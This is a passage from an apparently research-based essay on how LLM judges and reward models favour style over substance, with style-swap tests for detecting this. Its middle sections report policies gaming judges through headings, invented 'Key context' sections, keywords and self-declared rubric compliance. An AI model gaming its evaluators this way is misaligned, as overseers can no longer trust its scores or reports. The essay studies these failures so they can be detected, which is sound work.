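| Siding with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Acknowledging the user's feelings | 98.1% | 97.6% | 77.6% | 3.7% |

Even four random examples reduced verdict flips more than the training did, so consistency under reordering must be a fairly shallow property and a poor measure of moral progress.

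The chosen examples also reduced siding with both narrators to 26.8%, though this measure counts only cases where the model clears both people, so a model could lower its score by blaming narrators more readily in general. But the examples also raised framing acceptance to 29.0% and led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples and 103 with random examples. The untrained model scored these replies and the 31B model did not check them, so the exact framing figures are doubtful, but the increases are far larger than the change from training.

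These examples went to the model that wrote the answers, not to a judge, so the result is not direct evidence about exemplar-based rewards. It does show how strongly a few examples can change a model's manner. The chosen examples nearly eliminated both hedging and sympathy, whether or not a user needed either.

### How far the result extends

These results come from one small model, with one training run per configuration. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The same broad pattern appeared in all three runs, which makes a fluke less likely. A larger model might behave differently, since it would have more moral knowledge for the reward to draw out.

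The policy also judged its own answers, so it may have rewarded them for sounding like its own writing. No run used a separate, frozen judge, so the register could come from self-judgement or from rewarding argument quality in general. Other researchers have built rewards that could help separate these possibilities. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes training in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, where a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the policy's moral reasoning, partly on whether it supports the action taken. However, nobody had checked that judge against human moral judgements.

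*MoralReason* (2025) rewards the decision as well as the reasoning, using the 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues. The policy has to choose the action that its assigned framework recommends. The decision reward measures agreement with that framework, so a policy can earn it by applying utilitarianism correctly even in a case where utilitarianism recommends a bad action.

The experiment's most important limit as evidence about style imitation is that the judge's prompt contained no exemplars. The policy moved towards the style the judge already preferred, which happened to favour "must". Exemplars like the approved answer to Mara's dilemma, with its sympathetic opening and closing caveat, might well have produced a softer tone. The experiment supports the idea that a judge's rewards can change how a model argues without improving its moral judgement. It doesn't show which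 style a given set of exemplars would teach, or whether comparison with sound moral answers would also improve judgement.

### Is a decisive register a fault?

Some of the new directness is probably an improvement. Cheng and colleagues found that language models avoided clear guidance on general advice questions 84% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Six balanced paragraphs are little help to someone who asks what to do about a dangerous driver. Pulipaka and colleagues also treat a reply as a failure if it obscures a conclusion that its own analysis supports.

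Decisive advice can be cold, and Pulipaka and colleagues show that this benchmark can miss the coldness. They had a model answer 200 users in blunt commands, with no sympathy and no hedging. The benchmark's scorers found little wrong, but 56.5% of the replies failed when a judge separately assessed how well they responded to what users had shared. The trained 4B policy seems to have avoided this problem, since it acknowledged users' feelings about as often as before. It also recognised ambiguity slightly more often, in 19.1% of the ambiguous scenarios, up from 16.0%.

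Greater consistency is only a limited improvement in moral judgement. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that consistency should give way to recognisable moral or contextual reasons, as long as the model makes them clear. The order of two options is never such a reason, so the policy was right to become less sensitive to it. But a model should still respond when a relevant fact changes, and these benchmarks didn't test that.

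Losing "though" and "even if" is harder to defend, because a policy that learns to drop concessions may drop useful ones along with the empty ones. The caveat about the doctor in the approved answer to Mara is an example of a useful one.

Decisiveness also makes errors more persuasive. "You must tell your sister today" and "You must respect your father's wishes" are equally firm, but only the first protects the child in the car. After training, the 4B policy was more likely to give firm instructions like these but, on the available evidence, no more likely to choose the right one. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that such a model, used as a moral adviser, would express whatever premises a user brought in confident language, and that consistency checks would hide the problem.

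## Where has a rewarded style spread unplanned?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues looked for changes in style, but other developers have found a rewarded style by accident, sometimes after it had already reached users. The case closest to moral advice is one of the older ones.

### Reassurance for everyone

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless, using judgements from a feedback model instead of from people. The feedback model read a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful reply. Its prompt also contained example comparisons prepared by the researchers. They trained a preference model partly on these choices and used its scores as the reward.

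When trained for too long, the model could become overly harsh with users who sent harmful prompts. It could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to those prompts. Asked in one test whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea as false and harmful, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

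The verdict in that answer is right, but the user hadn't mentioned feeling worthless. The feedback model was instructed under one principle to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, which could have led it to favour warmth. The researchers didn't trace the reassurance to a particular principle or example, or count how often it appeared. Crowdworkers still rated models trained this way as more harmless than the alternatives, so the boilerplate isn't evidence that the training made answers worse overall.

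### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in much more detail how a habit spread through a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

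The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The instruction to be playful could explain part of this difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't explain why.

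A third of goblin mentions still came from outside Nerdy, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This is compatible with mentions being heavily concentrated in Nerdy answers. If goblins went from appearing in 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.05% of other answers, Nerdy's share of all mentions would stay the same.

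### From rewarded answers to training examples

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's outputs.
4. Developers reuse some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to write the word.

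The fourth step matters most because fine-tuning trains the model on the whole answer, including words that had nothing to do with why someone selected it. The model can then keep using those words even if they earn no reward. Because it also uses them more often, any later reward for them has more uses to reinforce.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. They increased again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, so the Nerdy prompt cannot have been the only cause.

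OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". A word filter is practical for goblins because few answers need them. It would work badly on the closing caveats of moral advice, because empty caveats can use similar words to essential ones.

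### Does a habit stay with the prompt that taught it?

OpenAI investigated after the fact and doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so its explanation relies on timing and correlations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the spread directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned small models on answers that mentioned goblins, always under the same system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question), then tried other prompts.

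After Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under others. When the researchers instead trained it under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly under that line, where goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common than under other prompts.

Earlier training could remove this containment. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then continued the same training under a specific one. These are the shares of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific prompts:

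| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once the model showed the habit by default, more training under one specific prompt strengthened it everywhere. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's behaviour in every context. The effects of training spread widely when it changes the default persona, but tend not to spread when the training prompt calls up a very different character.

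If the same holds for ChatGPT, the Nerdy reward alone may not have been enough to spread the goblins. Reusing answers in fine-tuning could have mattered more, by moving goblins out of the Nerdy setting and into ordinary training. GPT-5.1 may also have already had a slight tendency to mention them. But this is only a plausible reading, because OpenAI's models are much larger and the original reward worked through reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on goblin answers.

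Developers who train a model on moral dilemmas would probably use an ordinary assistant prompt, and the habit spread widely under that kind of prompt in these experiments. The model might then open with a sentence such as "This is a painful position" when answering people who have no dilemma.

### Openings, headings and keywords

Smaller cases show other ways a style can spread. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a small Qwen model opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately". The researchers found the habit by having GPT-4o look through batches of responses for templates and odd text. The reward came from a different model, which was trained on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers.

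In that dataset, telling the truth often meant breaking bad news. In one example, an activist asks how preparations for her protest are going, and answering honestly means telling her that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a natural way to begin such an answer, so the reward model may have learned to treat the phrase as a sign of honesty, much as a judge might treat an exemplar's tone as a sign of good reasoning. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

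Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, came across a formatting habit during 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. After about 400 steps, Qwen3-4B's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

The model hadn't learned the answers. In a closer check of 150 questions at the end of training, 6.7% of its answers contained the reference answer or its main words, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's answers correct, but 85% of those contained neither the reference answer nor its main words. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, which doesn't match the table. Su also doesn't fully explain why judged accuracy was so much lower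 in this check than the 95% on the training curve.

The layout had changed. The model now used headings, bullet points, bold text and often a made-up section called "Key context". GPT-4o gave nearly all the answers the same grade each time Su repeated the judging, so the high marks weren't random errors. When GPT-4o reformatted other models' answers in a similar way, their judged accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points. Some of that rise could be real if GPT-4o corrected a few answers while reformatting them, despite instructions to leave the content alone.

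In this case, the judge's long prompt contained worked examples of each grade. Su later replaced it with a five-line prompt that had no examples and never saw the problem again. This is only weak evidence that the examples caused the problem, because the new judge differed in other ways and most runs with the old judge had also been normal.

A style can also spread without any change to a model's weights. In the compliance-review case from Wahi, the optimiser had no information about which keywords the judge favoured. It found them by keeping instructions that scored well.

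Some of the rise in the agent's pass rate may have been deserved, though Wahi treats all of it as camouflage. The same kind of judge had failed an agent for leaving out the expected phrase, even though the agent found the right defect and gave a valid reason. Adding the phrase could have helped other sound explanations pass, along with unsound ones. The compliance suites also had fewer than 20 cases each, so a few answers could change the rate a lot.

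Researchers studying other questions also mention such habits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained to write counselling replies went from almost never starting with "Okay" to doing so about 60% of the time. A model trained on stories came to use "galactic" in almost all of them. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to imitate human conversation drifted into long replies that kept reaffirming what the other person had said. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but others emerged.

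Like style, claims of correctness can win a judge's approval, as they did in *OPD Before RL* (2026). The answers' average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the judge had to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each criterion it marked as met. The second grading was stricter in general, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

### Which habits get noticed?

These reports are a poor basis for estimating how common style imitation is, because developers tend to write up striking cases and never describe most of their training runs in public. Of the main cases, only Su's includes a useful count of total runs. Twelve of the 16 runs used GPT-4o as a judge during training, and one of those 12 developed the habit, but a different judge or a longer run could easily give another rate.

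Habits that are easy to see are also more likely to be reported. People notice a goblin in an answer about software, and a jump from 5% to 95% on a test makes them suspicious. But tactful openings and closing caveats are already common in careful moral advice, so if the frequency of either rose from 60% to 95%, a developer might well take the change for better manners, or even better judgement.

None of these cases shows whether moral reasoning suffers when a style spreads. In Su's and Wahi's work, separate measures of substance hardly changed while the judged score rose, but the tasks were factual questions and legal review. Anthropic's model answered moral questions, and crowdworkers compared its answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, but they didn't check whether it overlooked relevant considerations more often as the reassurance spread. A developer would need to know this about the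 nephew in Mara's dilemma.

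## How do paraphrase and style-swap tests detect imitation?

If a policy's scores rise while stock openings and caveats spread through its answers, a developer needs to test separately whether the judge rewards that style and whether the policy raised its score by using it. A judge can reward a style that the policy doesn't exploit, as happened in one CHERRL run with a bonus for a kind tone. A policy can also adopt a style that the judge doesn't reward. In the experiment on moral arguments, the policy used more bullet points even though the judge slightly disfavoured them. Tracking words such as "must" during training shows that a style has spread, but not how much it added to the score.

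In a paraphrase test, a person or a model rewords an answer without changing its meaning, and the judge scores it again. In a style-swap test, sound and unsound answers are each rewritten so that they appear in two styles, and the judge scores every combination.

### Testing the judge

Suppose a developer collects sound and unsound answers to many moral dilemmas and writes each one both in the exemplars' style and in a plain style. The judge's average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

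| | Exemplar style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 9 | 6 |
| Unsound answers | 7 | 4 |

The exemplar style adds 3 points whether or not the answer is sound, and soundness adds 2 points in either style. This judge rewards sound reasoning, but it rewards style more, so an unsound answer in the exemplar style scores 7, while a sound answer in the plain style scores 6.

A developer who only compared approved answers with rejected ones could easily miss this. If the approved answers were sound and polished and the rejected ones were unsound and plain, the judge's average scores would be 9 and 4, and it would seem excellent.

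The style bonus may also depend on the quality of the answer. If the sound plain answers had scored 8 instead of 6, style would add 1 point to a sound answer and 3 to an unsound one. The sound plain answer would then beat the unsound styled one by 8 to 7. A developer who restyled only sound answers would underestimate how much style helps unsound ones.

An ordinary paraphrase test can miss the bonus. If every paraphrase keeps a sympathetic opening and a closing caveat, the judge can add the same 3 points each time and appear consistent.

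The answers to Mara's dilemma show how hard it is to make a fair swap. The blunt answer has the right verdict, but it isn't a plain version of the approved answer, because it leaves out the possibility that a doctor finds something harmless. A fairer plain version would be:

> You promised, and your dad's health is his own business, so you can keep quiet about that. But the boy hasn't agreed to any risk, and no promise covers putting him in danger. I'd tell your dad you have to speak, then tell your sister today. Nobody knows yet why your dad blacks out, though a doctor might find it's harmless.

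Changing a morally relevant fact in the dilemma, such as who drives the nephew to school, can also make the approved answer unsound without altering its style.

### Testing the policy

To test the policy, a developer can take its answers to the same prompts from before and after training and have another model rewrite them all in one neutral style. The judge then scores both the originals and the rewrites. Suppose these are the averages:

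| | Original wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 4.5 |
| After training | 8 | 5 |

Scores rose by 3 points for the original answers but by only 0.5 for the neutral versions. About five sixths of the gain disappears when the answers share a style, so most of it came from style.

The policy's reasoning may still have improved substantially. If the neutral style is the plain style from the first table, this judge scores a sound answer only 2 points higher than an unsound one. An average of 4.5 then means 25% of the answers were sound, and an average of 5 means 50% were. The policy could have doubled its share of sound answers while its use of the exemplar style grew from a sixth of its answers to all of them. A judge that gives substance little weight makes real progress look small, so the developer needs the result of the style-swap test to interpret this one.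 A reference evaluator should also score the neutral versions.

No published study appears to have run this before-and-after test on a policy trained against exemplars. *OPD Before RL* comes close. It regraded science answers, denying credit for mere claims of correctness, but it changed the judge's instructions, not the answers. The answers came from two policies that had started from different kinds of training. Asked for a physics derivation, one policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. The other policy wrote out formulas for the same problem and scored 0.648.

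When the same judge regraded the answers that a keyword search had flagged, the first policy's average score fell by about half and the second policy's hardly changed. This is partly because the search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and only 1.7% of the second's, so the second average could not have fallen by more than 0.017.

Regrading an answer with an instruction to ignore its style avoids the risk that a rewriter damages it. But this works only if the judge follows the instruction, and judges often can't.

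### When a rewrite changes more than style

A rewriter can spoil either test by removing substance. If it cuts the remark about the doctor as padding, the plain version deserves a lower score, and the developer will mistake the difference for a style bonus. Rewriters also make unrequested improvements. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is told to change.

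Their solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose an answer $y$ has the style under study. The rewriter first removes the style, which gives $\text{Re}(y,0)$, and then puts it back, which gives $\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)$. The estimated effect of the style on the reward $R$ is the difference between the two rewrites:

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

The formula compares the scores of two rewritten texts and leaves out the original answer's score. The rewriter corrects typos in both texts, so the effect of the corrections cancels out. For answers that lack the style, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Averaging the score differences over many answers gives the style's overall effect.

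Reber and colleagues checked the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in about 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. From those two versions, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

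In several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was also much smaller with RATE, which rewrites each answer twice, than with a simple comparison of long and short answers. Long answers differ from short ones in other ways too, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" could come from how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

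The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of everything else. Moral answers could easily violate the first assumption, because a rewriter aiming for the exemplars' style may add a caveat, while one aiming for a plain style may cut one. If those caveats add important content, RATE attributes that content's effect on the score to style.

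People therefore still need to check the content. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite scientific ideas in various styles, and two annotators compared a sample of 320 rewrites with their sources. The annotators judged that 93.1% kept the scientific substance, including 97.5% of simple paraphrases but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped versions, which combined a grand vision, claims of novelty and promised applications. Those versions lost substance most often, and a developer would also expect them to earn the largest style bonus.

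For moral answers, a reader who hasn't seen the scores could list the considerations in each version, the weight given to each, and the verdict. The developer could then discard any pair whose lists differ.

### The first style swaps

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used style swaps to test nearly 40 reward models on chat, code, maths and safety. Each question had a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per question.

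For example, one reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which said that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, so the added commentary affected the score far more than the error did.

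The table shows how often three of the models preferred the better answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Which answer had the more elaborate style? | Skywork-Reward 8B | Nemotron-340B-Reward | SOLAR-10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 89.0% | 81.0% | 57.5% |
| Neither | 74.7% | 71.4% | 67.6% |
| The worse one | 46.6% | 56.1% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the worse answer looked more impressive. SOLAR's results show the opposite pattern, so it seems to favour concise answers. Its 69.4% in the hardest condition partly reflects this preference, so a developer needs to look at all three rows.

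The styles in RM-Bench also differed in content. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In the chat questions, the concise versions averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones over 350. A reward model that preferred a long answer with one mistake might have scored it higher for its extra information, some of which was correct.

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues took one chat model's answers to a popular benchmark and, in each test, altered all of them in the same way. They told GPT-4o-mini to change the style but keep every factual claim, and they inserted the factual errors themselves. A sarcastic, irritating tone cut the model's benchmark score by 96%, and compressing the answers cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%.

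These percentages don't measure how heavily the judge weighs tone and truth in general, because a sarcastic tone affects every sentence and the factual error affects only one. But moral answers have a similar imbalance, since leaving out the nephew changes very little of the text yet ruins the advice.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate each answer overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The judges may have formed an overall impression first and then given a style rating to match, so the rewriting results are better evidence that style influenced the scores.

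### What has changed since

The 2024 results come from reward models and judges that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Later studies test newer judges and improve on the method by comparing the judge's preferences with people's, or by checking whether a judge that ignores style can still recognise substance. Style still affects the scores in these studies, but the size of the effect varies widely between judges.

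In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewriting to exaggerate five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people compared the answers in each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers checked the majority preference against the preferences of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

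Comparing the models with people matters because favoring a style isn't always a mistake. The reward models strongly favored answers with lists, but so did people, and the models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases. With jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The chat models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If people who read Mara's dilemma also prefer a sympathetic opening, a small bonus for it may be reasonable.

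Vagueness is the most worrying of the five for moral advice, and it removes information as well as changing the style. In one example, the specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one is that exercise "supports health". A judge that favors vague answers could prefer advice to "think of everyone involved" over advice that names the child in the car.

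#### Rewording both answers

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten top reward models with 28 ways of altering a question and its two answers, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Both answers usually changed in the same way, so adding ten quotation marks might justify lower scores, but not a change in which answer ranks higher.

The alterations often changed which answer the reward models scored higher, sometimes so often that accuracy fell below chance. The model that was most accurate on the original questions was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations. This is evidence of instability more than of a bias toward any particular style, because a fixed bonus that both answers receive doesn't change which one scores higher.

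One of the alterations Wu and colleagues made was a true style swap. In the original maths questions, the correct solution always put its final number in a formatted box, and the wrong one always put it under an "Answer" heading. When they exchanged the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently relied on the box as well as the mathematics. A judge could use the same kind of shortcut if approved moral answers all ended with a caveat.

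Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its training loss for an answer $y$ to a question $x$, with human score $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, was:

$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises a difference between the answer's score and its paraphrase's score. The weight $\alpha$ was usually 10. On difficult chat questions, the alterations reduced accuracy by 16.6 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and by 8.7 points for the one trained with both terms.

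Part of that improvement came from the new model's lower starting accuracy, which was 66.4% on the unaltered questions, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model. The new model still did better on the altered questions (57.7% against 54.1%). Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy on these questions by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model, so nearly all the improvement was on other alterations. On safety questions, the new model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model even after the alterations.

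The more consistent reward model also seemed to select better answers. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, or its choices were used to train a chat model, Llama-3-70B preferred the results from the consistent one in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so its biases may have affected both the training and the evaluation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation might be a useful addition.

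Training on paraphrases can remove a style bonus only if the paraphrases change the style. If they all keep the sympathetic opening, the second term of the loss won't train the reward model to stop rewarding it.

#### Plain ideas against hyped ones

Ji and colleagues' test is the closest of these to the two-by-two table. The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, such as by sounding more confident. Others removed the idea's support (the "hollow" versions), introduced a flaw, or added useful detail. A few combined weak content with strong presentation.

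They measured three things. Style bias is the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled idea and of a simple paraphrase. Substance recognition is the share of pairs in which the idea with better content scored higher. The last measure is how often a strong idea in plain language outscored a weak one in persuasive language. These are the results for four general-purpose models that judged the ideas without any background literature:

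| Judge | Style bias | Better content scored higher | Strong plain idea beat weak hyped idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

Across all four judges and three kinds of background information, the averages were 0.566, 50.4% and 55.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that judging ideas directly is not robust. The warning is fair, but Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest of the four judges, lowers the averages considerably. Without it, the two percentages would be about 62% and 70%. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, possibly because ties count as failures and a judge that uses a narrow range of scores produces many ties.

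A judge can show low style bias simply because it gives nearly everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it received literature from the idea's field, but it scored 0% on both of the other measures because it gave nearly every idea the same score. Such a judge can also distort the neutral-style test of a policy. If it gives every neutral answer a 5, the policy will seem to have learned only style. A developer can rule this out by including some neutral answers of known quality and checking that the judge still scores the better ones higher.

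Small changes in score can also affect which ideas a judge selects from many candidates. After restyling, 4.6% of the top 5 ideas and 15.9% of the top 30 were different.

Asking the judges to think about the influence of style before scoring hardly helped. Average style bias rose from 0.566 to 0.581, and the two measures of how well the judges recognized substance rose to 55.1% and 57.1%. Ji and colleagues also trained a separate model to label the style for the judge. This raised the substance measures much more, to 75.9% and 89.9%, but reduced style bias only to 0.501.

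#### Ignoring the language of an answer

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation, gives more evidence that an instruction may not be enough. The researchers gave seven judges multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer, and told them not to consider the language of the answers. In half of the comparisons, the right answer was in English and the wrong one was in another language. In the other half, the languages were reversed. Professional translators produced the texts, so the content should have been nearly the same in all 15 languages.

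When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English. A judge with no preference would be equally accurate whichever language the right answer was in, so these judges favoured English. With questions in other languages, the results were mixed. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favoured English, and M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the language of the question.

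Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the judges simply preferred familiar text. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Judges tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but the correlation was modest, about −0.3 to −0.4. Even after the researchers accounted for perplexity, the language of an answer helped to explain a judge's preference, especially for less widely used languages such as Yoruba.

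Translation changes far more than the style of an English answer, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about moral exemplars. The result is still evidence against explaining style bias by predictability alone. A judge that has just read the exemplars can probably predict similar answers easily, but correcting for predictability might not remove all of the extra score they receive.

### Does the policy's style follow the exemplars?

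None of these audits used moral dilemmas or showed that a policy will learn the style its judge prefers. Reber and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation for RATE, which measures only the reward model.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that a reward model's preference for style carries over to the policy trained on its scores. They compared four reward models, each trained on a different dataset, and the four resulting policies. The less style affected a reward model's scores on the chat questions, the less its policy's benchmark score depended on length and formatting. However, four cases are very few, and the datasets differed in more than style.

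A retraining test would be more convincing, though no published experiment appears to have run one with approved moral answers. The developer would rewrite every exemplar in a blunt style, keeping its reasoning and verdict, and have people check the result. They would then train one set of policies with the original exemplars and another with the blunt ones, all from the same starting model and on the same dilemmas. Each set would need several runs, because two runs with the same exemplars can also end up with different styles.

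If the policies become polished with the original exemplars and blunt with the blunt ones, they are copying the exemplars' style. If they become polished in both cases, the style probably comes from the judge's preferences. That seems to be where the firm tone came from in the experiment on moral arguments, since the judge saw no exemplars. The experiments on reward-seeking used the same logic.

The developer should also rewrite the answers from both sets of policies in a neutral style and compare their scores for substance. Equal scores would mean that the exemplars' style affected only how the policies write. Lower scores for the policies trained with the polished exemplars would suggest that the style bonus had drawn training away from reasoning.

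Another set of runs could keep the polished style but spoil the reasoning, for example by removing the nephew from the approved answer and advising Mara to keep her promise. If the policies' answers still took people like the nephew into account as often as before, the exemplars' reasoning could not have contributed much to the training.

When the exemplars are in a frozen judge's prompt, the developer can first run a test without any training, by replacing the polished exemplars with the blunt ones and having the judge rescore a stored set of answers. If "This is a painful position" earns extra points only while the polished exemplars are in the prompt, the bonus comes from them. If it earns the same extra points with the blunt ones, rewriting the exemplars is unlikely to help, and the developer will have to change the judge.

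## How does style imitation relate to reward-model overoptimization?

A style swap measures a judge's bias at one moment, while studies of overoptimization track a whole training run as the policy raises its score from an imperfect judge. True quality often rises with the score at first, then levels off or falls. Style imitation can produce this pattern, but it can also waste training effort without making the answers worse.

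### The classic curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those choices, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

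They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the weights. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

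Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the optimised policy, and $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting policy. The formula averages the logarithm of their ratio over the optimised policy's answers, so it gives zero if the two policies are identical. The distance $d$ is the square root of this average.

Suppose again that 30% of the starting policy's answers to Mara's dilemma open like the exemplar and 2% mention the nephew. If training made every answer open like the exemplar and changed nothing else, the KL divergence would be log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, and $d$ would be about 1.1. If training instead made every answer mention the nephew, $d$ would be about 2. The more useful change moves the policy further, so distance alone doesn't show whether a policy has improved.

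Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

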